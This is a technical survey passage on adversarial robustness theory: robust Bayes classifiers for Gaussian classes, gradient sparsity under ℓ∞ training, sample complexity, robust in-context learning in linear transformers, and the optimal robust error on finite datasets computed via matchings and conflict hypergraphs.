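The sample size $n$ has to grow only a little faster than $\epsilon^{-2}$, whatever the dimension, which looks far milder than the requirement for general classifiers. This scaling is possible because the theorem assumes that some function with a finite Barron seminorm attains the lowest expected loss. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so we can't use it to determine how large $n$ has to be before the limit is a good approximation.

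That assumption restricts the selection more than is apparent from the theorem. Expected cross-entropy is strictly convex in the score wherever there are data, so only one function can minimise it. The theorem then gives convergence to that function, whatever its gradient penalty. With the loss $|f-y|$ there can be many minimisers. But a function with a finite Barron seminorm is continuous, and it must equal 1 where label 1 is more likely and 0 where label 0 is. If both kinds of region exist, there must be a band of exact ties between them where the function can go from 0 to 1. The limit theorem therefore explains the choice only when there are such ties, and for cross-entropy any bias towards particular gradients must come from the penalty at a positive budget.

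### Sparse gradients under $\ell_\infty$ attacks

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the penalty is the average $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient $\nabla f$. A linear function $f(x) = w\cdot x+b$ has gradient $w$ everywhere, so the combined penalty is $\|w\|_1+\alpha\|w\|_2$. Such penalties tend to set many coordinates of $w$ exactly to zero. Lunk and colleagues propose that this is why adversarially trained image classifiers have cleaner saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the prediction. Ordinary training tends to produce maps that look like noise.

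The first test of the idea uses artificial data in a square. Both labels are equally likely in an inner square. Label 1 has probability 90% in the regions to the right of and below the inner square, and 10% in those to the left of and above it. No classifier can exceed 80% accuracy. Networks with 2,000 hidden neurons were trained on 1,000 examples at a perturbation budget of 0.24. With ordinary training, the boundary inside the inner square wound back and forth to fit individual examples. With adversarial training or the penalised objective, it was short and partly parallel to the axes, and under $\ell_2$ attacks it ran roughly along the diagonal.

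The perimeter explains the $\ell_2$ result well. The boundary has to join two opposite corners of the inner square, and the diagonal is the shortest path. For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the explanation is weaker. If the data are uniform, each small piece of boundary costs the sum of its horizontal and vertical extents, so every path between the corners that never doubles back has the same cost. The straight diagonal is as cheap as a staircase, and something other than the limiting perimeter must account for the axis-parallel pieces. (The label probabilities also jump between regions, which the theorem doesn't allow.)

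The next experiment used 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images of frogs and ships, a network with 4,096 hidden neurons and a perturbation budget of 0.0587. It measured the Hoyer sparsity of gradients, which is 0 when all coordinates have the same magnitude and 1 when only one is nonzero.

| Training method | Hoyer sparsity of the gradients |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with or without weight decay | about 0.12 |
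| Adversarial | 0.20 |
| Penalised objective | 0.22 |

The increase is clear, but a vector of 3,072 independent Gaussian numbers would score about 0.21, so these gradients are sparse only compared with those from ordinary training.

Deeper networks, which the theorem doesn't cover, show the same trend. For an 18-layer network on all of CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, the gradients became sparser as the $\ell_\infty$ budget increased. Most of their coordinates were close to zero, though very few were exactly zero. On CIFAR-10, training against $\ell_2$ attacks did not raise Hoyer sparsity, and weight decay alone had little effect. Independently of the limit theorem, this is good evidence that the attack norm causes the sparsity.

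The theorem applies to networks whose objective exceeds the global minimum by an amount that vanishes faster than $\epsilon_n$. It does not guarantee that training gets this close or address which solution gradient descent selects. In practice the perturbation budget also stays fixed, and the robust optimum then need not be close to any ordinary Bayes classifier.

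## Gaussian classes in many dimensions: how the norm changes the classifier

Gaussian classes are one of the few multidimensional cases with a formula for the robust Bayes classifier at every budget. In one dimension, the budget could only move the threshold, but in $\mathbb{R}^d$ it can also rotate the boundary, by an amount that depends on the attack norm.

Let the labels $y = \pm 1$ be equally likely. Inputs with label $y$ follow a Gaussian with mean $y\mu$ and identity covariance, so the noise is independent across coordinates and has variance 1 in each.

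### The best direction for each norm

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $w\cdot x$. For an example with label $y$, the quantity $y\,w\cdot x$ is positive when the prediction is right. It has mean $\mu\cdot w$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$, and the worst attack lowers it by $\epsilon\|w\|_*$, where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual of the attack norm. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the robust error is

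$$R^\epsilon(w) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_*}{\|w\|_2}\right),$$

so the best direction maximises the fraction.

Since $\epsilon\|w\|_*$ is the largest value of $z\cdot w$ over all perturbations $z$ of size at most $\epsilon$, the numerator is the smallest value of $(\mu-z)\cdot w$. As long as $\mu$ lies outside the perturbation set, exchanging the maximum and the minimum gives

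$$\max_{\|w\|_2=1}\;\min_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}(\mu-z)\cdot w \;=\; \min_{\|z\|\le\epsilon}\|\mu-z\|_2 .$$

The optimal $w$ is therefore $\mu - z^*$, where $z^*$ is the allowed perturbation closest to $\mu$. Its robust error is $\Phi(-\|\mu-z^*\|_2)$.

- **$\ell_2$ attacks.** The closest point lies on the line from the origin to $\mu$, so $w$ keeps the direction of $\mu$. The boundary is the same at every budget below $\|\mu\|_2$.
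- **$\ell_\infty$ attacks.** Each coordinate of $z^*$ moves towards $\mu_i$ by at most $\epsilon$, which leaves $w_i = \mathrm{sign}(\mu_i)\max(|\mu_i|-\epsilon,0)$. Every coordinate of the mean shrinks by $\epsilon$, and those no larger than $\epsilon$ disappear.
- **$\ell_1$ attacks.** The adversary does best to spend its budget on the largest coordinates. The optimal weights cut these down to a common level and leave the smaller ones alone.

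### Why no other classifier does better

The calculation so far covers only linear rules. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, proved that the best linear rule is optimal among all measurable classifiers. In their proof, the adversary subtracts $z^*$ from every example with label 1 and adds it to every example with label $-1$. The attacked classes are Gaussians with means $\pm(\mu-z^*)$, and even their Bayes classifier has an error of $\Phi(-\|\mu-z^*\|_2)$. The linear rule achieves this error, so neither the classifier nor the adversary can do better.

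The theorem also covers other covariance matrices $\Sigma$ and any closed, convex perturbation set that is symmetric about the origin. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020) restate it in a simple form in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*. The vector $z^*$ now minimises $(\mu-z)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$, and the optimal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z^*)$.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found that an $\ell_2$ budget shifts the boundary when class sizes are unequal, as in the one-dimensional calculation. They also found that with a third class, the optimal classifier can change abruptly as the budget grows. For example, take unit-variance classes at $-2$, 0 and 2 with shares of 35%, 30% and 35%. At a budget of about 0.35, the best rule that never predicts the middle class becomes better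 than the best rule that uses all three labels. The latter rule's interval for the middle class is still about 1.8 wide at that budget.

### One strong coordinate and a hundred weak ones

Suppose $\mu$ has one coordinate of 1 and a hundred coordinates of 0.1. The weak coordinates together contribute as much to $\|\mu\|_2^2$ as the strong one, so the ordinary Bayes classifier benefits from all of them. Its clean error is $\Phi(-\sqrt2) = 0.079$, compared with 0.159 for a classifier that uses only the strong coordinate.

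Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2, an attack can change all 101 coordinates at once. It lowers the Bayes classifier's score by $0.2\times(1+100\times0.1) = 2.2$, which is more than the average score of 2. The Bayes classifier's robust error is therefore 0.556, worse than guessing. The robust optimum gives the weak coordinates zero weight and has a robust error of $\Phi(-0.8) = 0.212$.

| $\ell_\infty$ budget | Optimal weights: strong, each weak | Robust error of the optimum | Its clean error | Robust error of the ordinary Bayes classifier |
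|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0.1 | 0.079 | 0.079 | 0.079 |
| 0.05 | 0.95, 0.05 | 0.142 | 0.088 | 0.153 |
| 0.1 | 0.9, 0 | 0.184 | 0.159 | 0.262 |
| 0.2 | 0.8, 0 | 0.212 | 0.159 | 0.556 |
| 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.309 | 0.159 | 0.993 |

Clean accuracy falls only as the budget rises to 0.1. The classifier then stays the same until the budget reaches 1. At that point the adversary can also erase the signal in the strong coordinate, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%.

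An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.2 has a much smaller effect. The Bayes classifier remains optimal, with a clean error of 0.079 and a robust error of 0.112. Deleting the weak coordinates would now raise the robust error to 0.212. Part of the difference is the size of the attack, because an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2 in 101 dimensions allows a Euclidean change of up to 2.0. An $\ell_2$ adversary with a budget of 2.0 could make the classes indistinguishable.

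Some features help on clean data but are useless under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute these "non-robust features" to a mismatch between the attack norm and the geometry of the data. When the perturbation set has the same shape as the Gaussian's contours, the same classifier is optimal for every perturbation budget that leaves the classes distinguishable.

### Is the loss of accuracy a matter of model complexity?

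A well-known example by Tsipras and colleagues has the same structure. As Dobriban and colleagues describe it, one coordinate equals the label with probability $q$ and its opposite otherwise. The remaining coordinates are Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean $\eta y$. With enough of these weak coordinates, a classifier can be almost perfect on clean data.

Now allow an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $2\eta$, with $2\eta$ below 1. The adversary can change the mean of the weak coordinates from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, which is their mean under the opposite label. An attacked label-1 example then looks like a clean label-$(-1)$ example, except that its strong coordinate equals 1 with probability $q$ instead of $1-q$. Any region of inputs is therefore at most $q/(1-q)$ times as likely to contain the attacked example as the clean one. A prediction of 1 is correct for the attacked example but wrong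 for the clean one. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so

$$1-(\text{robust error}) \;\le\; \frac{q}{1-q}\times(\text{clean error}).$$

With $q = 0.95$, a classifier with a clean error of 1% has a robust error of at least 81%. A classifier that uses only the strong coordinate has an error of 5% with or without the attack.

The argument above makes no assumption about the classifier, so a more complex model can't avoid the bound. Added complexity doesn't help in the Gaussian example either, because the rule with the higher clean error is the robust optimum over all classifiers. Morris and colleagues, however, describe the bound as a result about linear classifiers, and they cite Nakkiran's reply that robustness conflicts with simplicity, not accuracy.

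Nakkiran's explanation fits a different kind of problem, where the two classes are more than $2\epsilon$ apart. Some classifier then has zero clean error and zero robust error, although its boundary may be complicated. A linear model that must trade clean accuracy against robust accuracy on such data is too simple. When the classes overlap after the attack, a trade-off can remain no matter how flexible the model is.

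Morris and colleagues' bound on how far the boundary can move is consistent with this because its constant can be large. In the example with 101 coordinates, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of only 0.1 rotates the boundary by 45 degrees.

### What adversarial training finds with unlimited data

For these Gaussian classes, a surrogate loss doesn't lead a linear model away from the best direction. Let $G$ be a standard normal variable. The adversarial surrogate risk of the weights $w$ is

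$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_*+\|w\|_2\,G\big).$$

The random term has the same distribution for all weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, so if $\phi$ is strictly decreasing, the vector with the largest $\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ has the lowest risk. This vector points in the robust optimal direction, whatever the length and the loss. The choice of loss affects only how long the weights become. With the sigmoid loss, longer weights always reduce the risk, so no minimiser exists, but the best direction at each length is still the robust optimal one.

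*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) proves a version of this for $\ell_2$ attacks and any covariance matrix. For smooth, strictly convex, decreasing losses such as the logistic loss, the minimiser exists, is unique and points in the robust Bayes direction. Dobriban and colleagues also identify broad settings in which minimising a convex surrogate over linear classifiers gives the robust optimum. These results are compatible with the finding that no convex loss is calibrated for linear models under attack, because calibration in that sense must hold for every distribution.

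The result requires the budget $\epsilon$ to be smaller than $\|\mu\|$ in the attack norm. Then, as the weights move from zero in the robust optimal direction $u$, the risk initially changes at the rate $\phi'(0)(\mu\cdot u-\epsilon\|u\|_*)$, which is negative, so the minimiser isn't zero.

Once $\epsilon \ge \|\mu\|$, the quantity $\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_*$ is zero or negative for every $w$. For a convex decreasing loss, Jensen's inequality then gives

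$$J(w)\;\ge\;\phi\big(\mu\cdot w-\epsilon\|w\|_*\big)\;\ge\;\phi(0).$$

Zero weights attain $\phi(0)$, so training returns a model that gives every input the same score, which is optimal at such budgets. But small nonzero weights can have a far higher robust error, as in the earlier ball example. In the example with 101 coordinates and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1, a tiny multiple of $\mu$ has a surrogate risk close to the minimum but a robust error of almost 100%.

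### How many examples a robust classifier needs

With finite data the learner has to estimate $\mu$. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studied Gaussian classes whose mean has Euclidean length $\sqrt d$. According to Dan and colleagues, the analysis assumes an $\ell_\infty$ budget of at most 1/4 and noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ of at most $d^{1/4}/32$ per coordinate. A single labelled example is then enough for a low clean error. When $\sigma$ is at its maximum, training a robust classifier takes between order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ and order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples.

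A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose every coordinate of $\mu$ is 1 or $-1$, and the learner uses the average of $n$ examples, each multiplied by its label, as its weight vector. Each weight then equals the matching coordinate of $\mu$ plus noise of size $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

1. The useful part of the score, $\mu\cdot w$, is about $d$, because the errors in different coordinates largely cancel.
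2. The attack lowers the score by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, in which the errors add up. When the noise dominates, this is about $0.8\,\epsilon d\sigma/\sqrt n$.
3. The useful part exceeds the loss only if $n > 0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ proportional to $d^{1/4}$, this is of order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$.

The gap between one example and many appears only in very high dimensions. With $\sigma = d^{1/4}/32$ and $\epsilon = 1/4$, the same calculation implies that a single example is also enough for a robust classifier until $d$ reaches about 600 million. The theorem establishes how the number of examples needed for robustness grows with $d$, but its constants don't explain why image classifiers need more data for robustness.

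Bhagoji and colleagues closed the logarithmic gap. They assumed that $\mu$ itself comes from a Gaussian distribution and computed the lowest average robust error that any learning rule can achieve for each $n$.

Dan and colleagues point out that two problems can be equally easy on clean data but differ greatly in difficulty under attack. In both of their examples, the mean has length 6 and the clean error is about one in a billion. The mean is spread evenly over all coordinates in the first example and lies entirely in one coordinate in the second. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $6/\sqrt d$, the lowest possible error is 50% for the first and, when $d$ is large, close to the clean error for the second.

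Their measure of difficulty is the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio, which for identity covariance is $r = 2\|\mu-z^*\|_2$, so the lowest robust error is $\Phi(-r/2)$. The proposed learner estimates the mean and covariance from clean examples, finds the closest perturbation $z^*$ for these estimates and computes the weights from the formula. It needs no adversarial examples. Its excess robust error is at most of order

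$$e^{-r^2/8}\,r\,\frac{d}{n},$$

and the paper proves a lower bound for any learner that matches this apart from lower-order terms in $r$.

The rate depends on $d/n$ in the same way as without an adversary. Robustness affects the rate only by reducing $r$, and the effect can be small. In the example with one strong and a hundred weak coordinates, $e^{-r^2/8}r$ is 1.04 for clean classification and 1.16 at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.2. This doesn't conflict with the gap found by Schmidt and colleagues, which concerns sample sizes of order $\sqrt d$, because the new learner needs more than $d$ examples to invert the estimated covariance matrix.

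Schmidt and colleagues used simple averaging, which converges to the direction of $\mu$ as the data grows. That direction isn't the robust optimum when the budget deletes or shrinks coordinates unevenly, whereas the estimator of Dan and colleagues still converges to the optimum. Dan and colleagues also cite three papers from 2019 showing that, with enough unlabelled data, robust learning needs no more labelled examples than ordinary learning.

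Javanmard and co-authors analysed adversarially trained linear models when the number of examples and the dimension grow at a fixed ratio. Estimation errors persist in this limit, and the analysis gives exact values for clean and robust accuracy instead of rates.

### Learning the robust rule from examples in a prompt

In a paper from October 2026, Kumano studies whether one model can learn the robust rule for many Gaussian problems. The model is a transformer, a network that processes a sequence of inputs. It performs in-context learning: it adapts to a new task from labelled demonstrations in its input, without changing its weights. Kumano uses linear attention, a simplification that makes the prediction a linear function of the query, so training can use the exact worst-case attack.

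Each task rotates the same pair of Gaussian classes by a random orthogonal matrix $U$. The model sees $N$ clean demonstrations and then a query that an adversary has moved by up to $\epsilon\sqrt d$ in Euclidean distance. The robust Bayes direction for the task is

$$U(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu,\qquad\text{where}\quad \tau\,\|(\Sigma+\tau I)^{-1}\mu\|_2=\epsilon\sqrt d .$$

This is the earlier formula for $\ell_2$ attacks and a general covariance. Without an adversary, $\tau = 0$ and coordinates with little noise get large weights. As the budget grows, $\tau$ grows and the weights approach the direction of $\mu$, so even an $\ell_2$ budget can rotate the boundary if the noise differs between coordinates. For two coordinates with mean 1 and variances 1 and 0.1, the Bayes weights are in the ratio 1 to 10. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 1.04, the ratio that minimizes robust error is 1 to 1.8. Switching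 from the Bayes weights to these lowers the robust error from 43% to 28% and raises the clean error from 0.05% to 0.7%.

Let $r$ now stand for the number of distinct variances among the directions in which $\mu$ has a component. Kumano proves that a transformer with at least $r$ layers can represent the robust rule for every task in the limit of many demonstrations. If adversarial training on $T$ tasks finds a global minimum of the training loss, within a bound on the weights, the excess robust error on any task is at most of order

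$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac1N .$$

Ordinary training learns the direction $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, so when $r \ge 2$ it leaves a fixed gap in robust error, even with unlimited tasks and demonstrations. For the same values of $r$, adversarial training leaves a fixed gap in clean error.

Kumano concludes that adversarial training seems necessary for robust in-context learning, at least in linear transformers. That holds for a comparison between the two training objectives, but the robust rule can still be learned from clean data. The estimator of Dan and colleagues does this by building the adversary into its formula.

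The guarantee assumes a global minimum, which gradient methods may not find in a deep model. A separate theorem covers gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It applies to a two-layer model with $r \le 2$ in which only the last matrix that determines attention is trained. The weight vector that the model applies to the query is then a linear function of the trained matrix plus a constant. This makes the adversarial loss convex and avoids the main difficulty of training several layers together. After training time $s$, the excess robust error is at most of order $1/s+1/\sqrt T+1/N$ if the trained matrix stays within a fixed bound.

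Kumano also finds that robust prediction can need more demonstrations than clean prediction. Suppose $\|\mu\|_2$ is of order $\sqrt d$, the variances stay within fixed bounds, and the adversary can remove all but a constant amount of the signal. In high dimensions, getting within a fixed distance of the lowest possible error then takes one demonstration for clean prediction and order $\sqrt d$ for robust prediction.

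The reason is that robust prediction requires a more accurate estimate of the direction of $\mu$. An angular error of $\theta$ reduces the signal by about $\|\mu\|_2\theta^2/2$. Clean prediction still works after losing a large share of a signal of size $\sqrt d$, but an attack leaves only a constant amount of signal, so $\theta^2$ has to be of order $1/\sqrt d$. Averaging $N$ demonstrations gives $\theta^2$ of order $1/N$, so $N$ must be of order $\sqrt d$.

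In simulations with $d = 100$ and $r = 10$, an adversarially trained ten-layer model essentially reached the robust Bayes error with 40,000 training tasks and 100,000 demonstrations per task. A two-layer model came close, so the depth condition is sufficient but not necessary. With 1,000 tasks and 1,000 demonstrations, adversarial training gave 94.0% clean and 77.6% robust accuracy, compared with 98.4% and 45.1% for ordinary training.

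Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with standard softmax attention to distinguish pairs of image classes not seen in training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. The adversary changed a compressed representation of each image rather than its pixels, so these figures aren't comparable with the usual robustness results for image classifiers.

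## Finite sets of labelled examples: the best robust error a dataset allows

Adversarial training uses a finite list of labelled examples. We can compute exactly the lowest robust error any classifier can achieve on this list, without a formula for the distribution the examples came from. With two classes, we only have to pair up examples that the adversary can make identical.

### Pairing up conflicting examples

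Two examples with opposite labels conflict if their perturbation sets overlap. For balls of radius $\epsilon$, this means the examples lie within $2\epsilon$ of each other. The adversary can then move both to the same point, so any classifier gets at least one of them wrong.

A matching is a set of conflicting pairs in which no example appears twice. Any classifier makes a robust error on at least one example in each pair, so its number of robust errors is at least the size of the largest matching.

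Some classifier makes exactly this many errors. By the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory, the largest matching has the same size as the smallest set of examples that includes at least one member of every conflicting pair. Suppose the classifier gives up on the examples in that set. The remaining examples don't conflict, so it can predict label 1 throughout the perturbation sets of the remaining label-1 examples and label 0 everywhere else. For $n$ equally weighted examples,

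$$\min_A R^\epsilon(A) = \frac{\text{size of the largest matching}}{n}.$$

In 2019, Bhagoji and colleagues proved a version of this for general distributions with two equally common classes. They pair all the mass of one class with the mass of the other. If $C$ is the smallest possible fraction of the mass in pairs that don't conflict, the lowest robust error is $(1-C)/2$. The best pairing also gives an optimal attack, which moves both members of each conflicting pair to a common point, as in the minimax theorem for populations.

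A small example has eight points on a line and a budget of 0.6, so two points with opposite labels conflict if they are at most 1.2 apart.

| Label | Positions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 2, 5.5, 6.5 |
| 1 | 1, 3, 6, 9 |

There are five conflicts: 0 with 1, 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 5.5 with 6, and 6 with 6.5. The largest matching has three pairs, for example 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 5.5 with 6. The lowest robust error is therefore 3/8, or 37.5%. One optimal classifier predicts label 1 only within 0.6 of 3 or 9, so its robust errors are at 1, 2 and 6.

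Seven of the eight points have a conflict, but giving up on the point at 6 resolves two conflicts. The order of pairing matters too. If we pair 1 with 2 first, the points at 0 and 3 have no partner left, and we find only two pairs.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest example, makes no clean errors on these eight points but gets seven wrong under attack. The optimal classifier above gets two wrong without an attack and three under attack. Giving up on 0 and 2, or on 1 and 3, instead of 1 and 2 would also be optimal.

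### Three classes can require randomness

Take three examples from three different classes, each with probability 1/3. Suppose every two perturbation sets overlap but no point belongs to all three. Under $\ell_2$ attacks, this happens at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1 for budgets from 0.5 up to $1/\sqrt3$, or about 0.577.

A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most one example of each conflicting pair. All three pairs conflict, so it is robust on at most one of the three examples, and its robust error is at least 2/3. A constant classifier achieves 2/3.

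A randomised classifier assigns probabilities to the labels at each point and draws its prediction from them. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose the perturbation before the draw. Where two perturbation sets overlap, the classifier can choose each of the two corresponding labels with probability 1/2, and elsewhere in a perturbation set it can predict the only possible label. Each example then has at least a 1/2 chance of a correct prediction wherever the adversary moves it, so the robust error is 1/2.

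No randomised classifier can do better. Let $q_1$, $q_2$ and $q_3$ be the lowest probabilities of a correct prediction that the adversary can force on the three examples. At a point that two examples can reach, the probabilities of their labels add up to at most 1, so

$$q_1+q_2\le 1,\qquad q_1+q_3\le 1,\qquad q_2+q_3\le 1.$$

Adding the inequalities gives $q_1+q_2+q_3\le 3/2$. The robust accuracy is a third of this sum, so it is at most 1/2.

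Once the budget reaches $1/\sqrt3$, the adversary can move all three examples to the centre of the triangle. The constraint becomes $q_1+q_2+q_3\le 1$, and the lowest robust error is 2/3 for both deterministic and randomized classifiers.

Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, solve the same example for unequal probabilities. If the most common class has probability $p$, the highest robust accuracy is $\max(p, 1/2)$ without a common point and $p$ with one. So the common point matters only if every class has less than half the data. (The paper prints these values as losses, but by its own linear program they are accuracies.)

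The triangle arrangement can't occur under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because if every two boxes in a set of axis-aligned boxes overlap, all of them share a point. Randomness can still help under these attacks. Suppose five examples from three classes form a ring in which each conflicts only with its two neighbours. A deterministic classifier can be robust on at most two of them, for an error of 3/5, but a randomised one can again reach 1/2.

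### Why two classes never need it

With two classes, we can turn any randomised classifier into a deterministic one that is at least as good. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that the randomised classifier predicts label 1 at $x$. We draw a single threshold $t$ between 0 and 1 at random and predict label 1 wherever $h(x) > t$.

Suppose the randomised classifier has a worst-case probability $q$ of being right on an example. If the label is 1, $h$ never falls below $q$ in the perturbation set, so the thresholded classifier is right throughout that set whenever $t < q$, which has probability $q$. If the label is 0, $h$ never rises above $1-q$, so the thresholded classifier is right throughout the set whenever $t \ge 1-q$, which also has probability $q$. Averaged over $t$, the deterministic classifiers are therefore at least as accurate under attack as the randomised one, and some threshold must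 do at least as well as the average.

This works because a single threshold determines the prediction at every point. With three classes, each point has two free probabilities, and a single threshold can't determine the prediction. *Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2021) presents the same fact as a property of linear programs: with two classes, some optimal solution has every $q$ equal to 0 or 1.

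### From pairs to groups

For any number of classes, Dai and colleagues list every group of examples from different classes whose perturbation sets share a point. They call the result a conflict hypergraph. If example $v$ has probability $p_v$, the highest robust accuracy is the value of the linear program

$$\max_q \sum_v p_v q_v \quad\text{subject to}\quad q_v\ge 0,\quad \sum_{v\in e} q_v\le 1 \text{ for every group } e.$$

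The constraints are necessary because the label probabilities at a shared point can't add up to more than 1. They are also sufficient because, at any point, a classifier can give each class the largest $q_v$ among its examples that can reach the point. These examples form a group, so the constraint guarantees that the probabilities add up to at most 1.

The dual program describes the attack. The adversary gives each group a weight and minimizes the total weight, while ensuring that the weights of the groups containing each example $v$ sum to at least $p_v$. It then moves the members of each group to their shared point. In the triangle, each pair has weight 1/6, so the adversary moves each example to each of its two overlaps half the time. The weights sum to 1/2, which is the robust accuracy.

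García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim found the corresponding result for general distributions, and they constructed the three-class example independently. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, restate their theorem. Let $\mu_i$ be the distribution of class $i$, scaled by its share of the data, and let $\tilde\mu_i$ be a version of it in which no mass has moved farther than $\epsilon$. Then

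$$1-\min_f R^\epsilon(f)=\min_{\lambda,\,\tilde\mu_i}\big\{\text{total mass of }\lambda \;:\; \tilde\mu_i\le\lambda \text{ for every class } i\big\}.$$

At each location, the smallest possible $\lambda$ equals the mass of the most common class there after the attack. The best guess is right on exactly this mass, so the adversary tries to minimize $\lambda$ by moving mass from different classes to the same locations. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim also express the problem as multimarginal optimal transport, which forms groups with up to one member from each class, whereas ordinary optimal transport forms pairs.

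The same three mathematicians proved that an optimal robust classifier exists for any finite number of classes. Their theorem covers attacks within $\epsilon$-balls in Euclidean space and allows randomised classifiers.

### Computed optima for image datasets

In their 2019 experiments, Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. They used classes 3 and 7 in each dataset, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. They computed the distance between every pair of images from different classes, marked the pairs within $2\epsilon$, and found the largest matching among them with a standard assignment algorithm.

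Adversarially trained networks made more errors than the optimum on the same images, and the gap grew with the budget. The true gap may have been larger, because the gradient-based attack used to measure the networks' errors may miss some harmful perturbations. Beyond a certain $\ell_2$ budget, training no longer converged.

The 2021 paper computed the lowest adversarial cross-entropy for the same pairs of classes, with 5,000 training images per class. The constraints on $q$ are unchanged, but the objective is now to minimise $-\sum_v p_v\log q_v$. Suppose one label-1 example conflicts with two label-0 examples. The classifier that minimises errors misclassifies the label-1 example, whereas the cross-entropy optimum gives the correct label a probability of 1/3 on that example and 2/3 on each of the other two.

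The lowest cross-entropy and the lowest robust error are both zero exactly when there are no conflicts. So we can compare the budgets at which conflicts begin with those at which training broke down.

| Two-class task, $\ell_2$ attacks | First conflicts between training images | Budget after which training failed to converge |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 3.0 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | about 4.0 | 1.5 |

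On MNIST, training still converged at some budgets large enough to create conflicts in the data. On Fashion-MNIST, it stopped converging above a budget of 4.8. On CIFAR-10, it failed at budgets where zero robust error on the training images was still possible. Conflicts can't explain that failure, so the cause must lie in the network or the training procedure. Bhagoji and colleagues suggest that too many perturbed images ended up close to the boundary.

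For Fashion-MNIST, Bhagoji and colleagues also report the cross-entropy of trained networks at two large budgets. If the adversary could make the classes indistinguishable, the lowest possible cross-entropy would be $\log 2$, or 0.693.

| Cross-entropy on attacked training images | Budget 4.6 | Budget 5.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.305 | 0.401 |
| Adversarial training | 0.349 | 0.451 |
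| Adversarial training with soft labels | 0.326 | 0.419 |

The paper's caption describes these numbers as accuracies, but they are losses. Ordinary adversarial training was 12 to 14% above the optimum. Training on soft labels, which are the optimal classifier's probabilities with a minimum for the correct class, closed between half and two thirds of the gap. A larger network reached 0.42 at a budget of 5.0 without soft labels. Changing the activation function made no significant difference in more than 15 attempts.

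The gap was larger for the error count than for cross-entropy, and on CIFAR-10 it was large for both. Bhagoji and colleagues conclude that using cross-entropy as a surrogate loss explains only part of the gap, since training doesn't fully minimise even cross-entropy.

The surrogate loss may still add to the robust error through ties, which arise easily when training examples have equal weight. If two examples conflict only with each other, the cross-entropy optimum gives both labels probability 1/2 where their perturbation sets overlap. As in the earlier examples with convex losses, scores that are close to zero but vary in sign then have almost the lowest possible loss, yet leave both examples open to attack. Exact ties seemed unlikely in a population, but they are common in a training set once the perturbation budget is large enough to create conflicts.

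Conflicts rarely arise under $\ell_\infty$ attacks at the usual budgets. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, the 2019 bound for the two MNIST classes was zero at almost every budget below 0.5. At 0.5 the adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the lowest possible error jumps to 50%. For CIFAR-10 the bound stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the common training budget of 8/255.

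### All classes at once

In the full ten-class problem, CIFAR-10's 5,000 training images per class allow about $10^{37}$ possible groups. Only groups with a common point matter, but finding them takes a lot of computation, so Dai and colleagues keep only the groups up to a certain size. Leaving out the larger groups' constraints cannot lower the computed accuracy, so the result is still a lower bound on the robust error.

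The shortened program exactly solves an easier game, in which the classifier receives a short list of labels that includes the correct one. In the triangle with a common point, keeping only pairs lowers the bound from 2/3 to 1/2, because a classifier that can rule out one label faces the same choice as it would if the three sets overlapped only in pairs.

Dai and colleagues also compute an upper bound on the lowest possible error, to check how far their lower bound falls below it. The two bounds were nearly equal at perturbation budgets common in practice. Computing a bound from the optimal errors for all pairs of classes was faster, but that bound was very loose. They report that the gap between adversarially trained networks and the optimum was much larger in multi-class problems than in two-class ones. Restricting a dataset to two classes can therefore make adversarial training look closer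 to optimal than it is.

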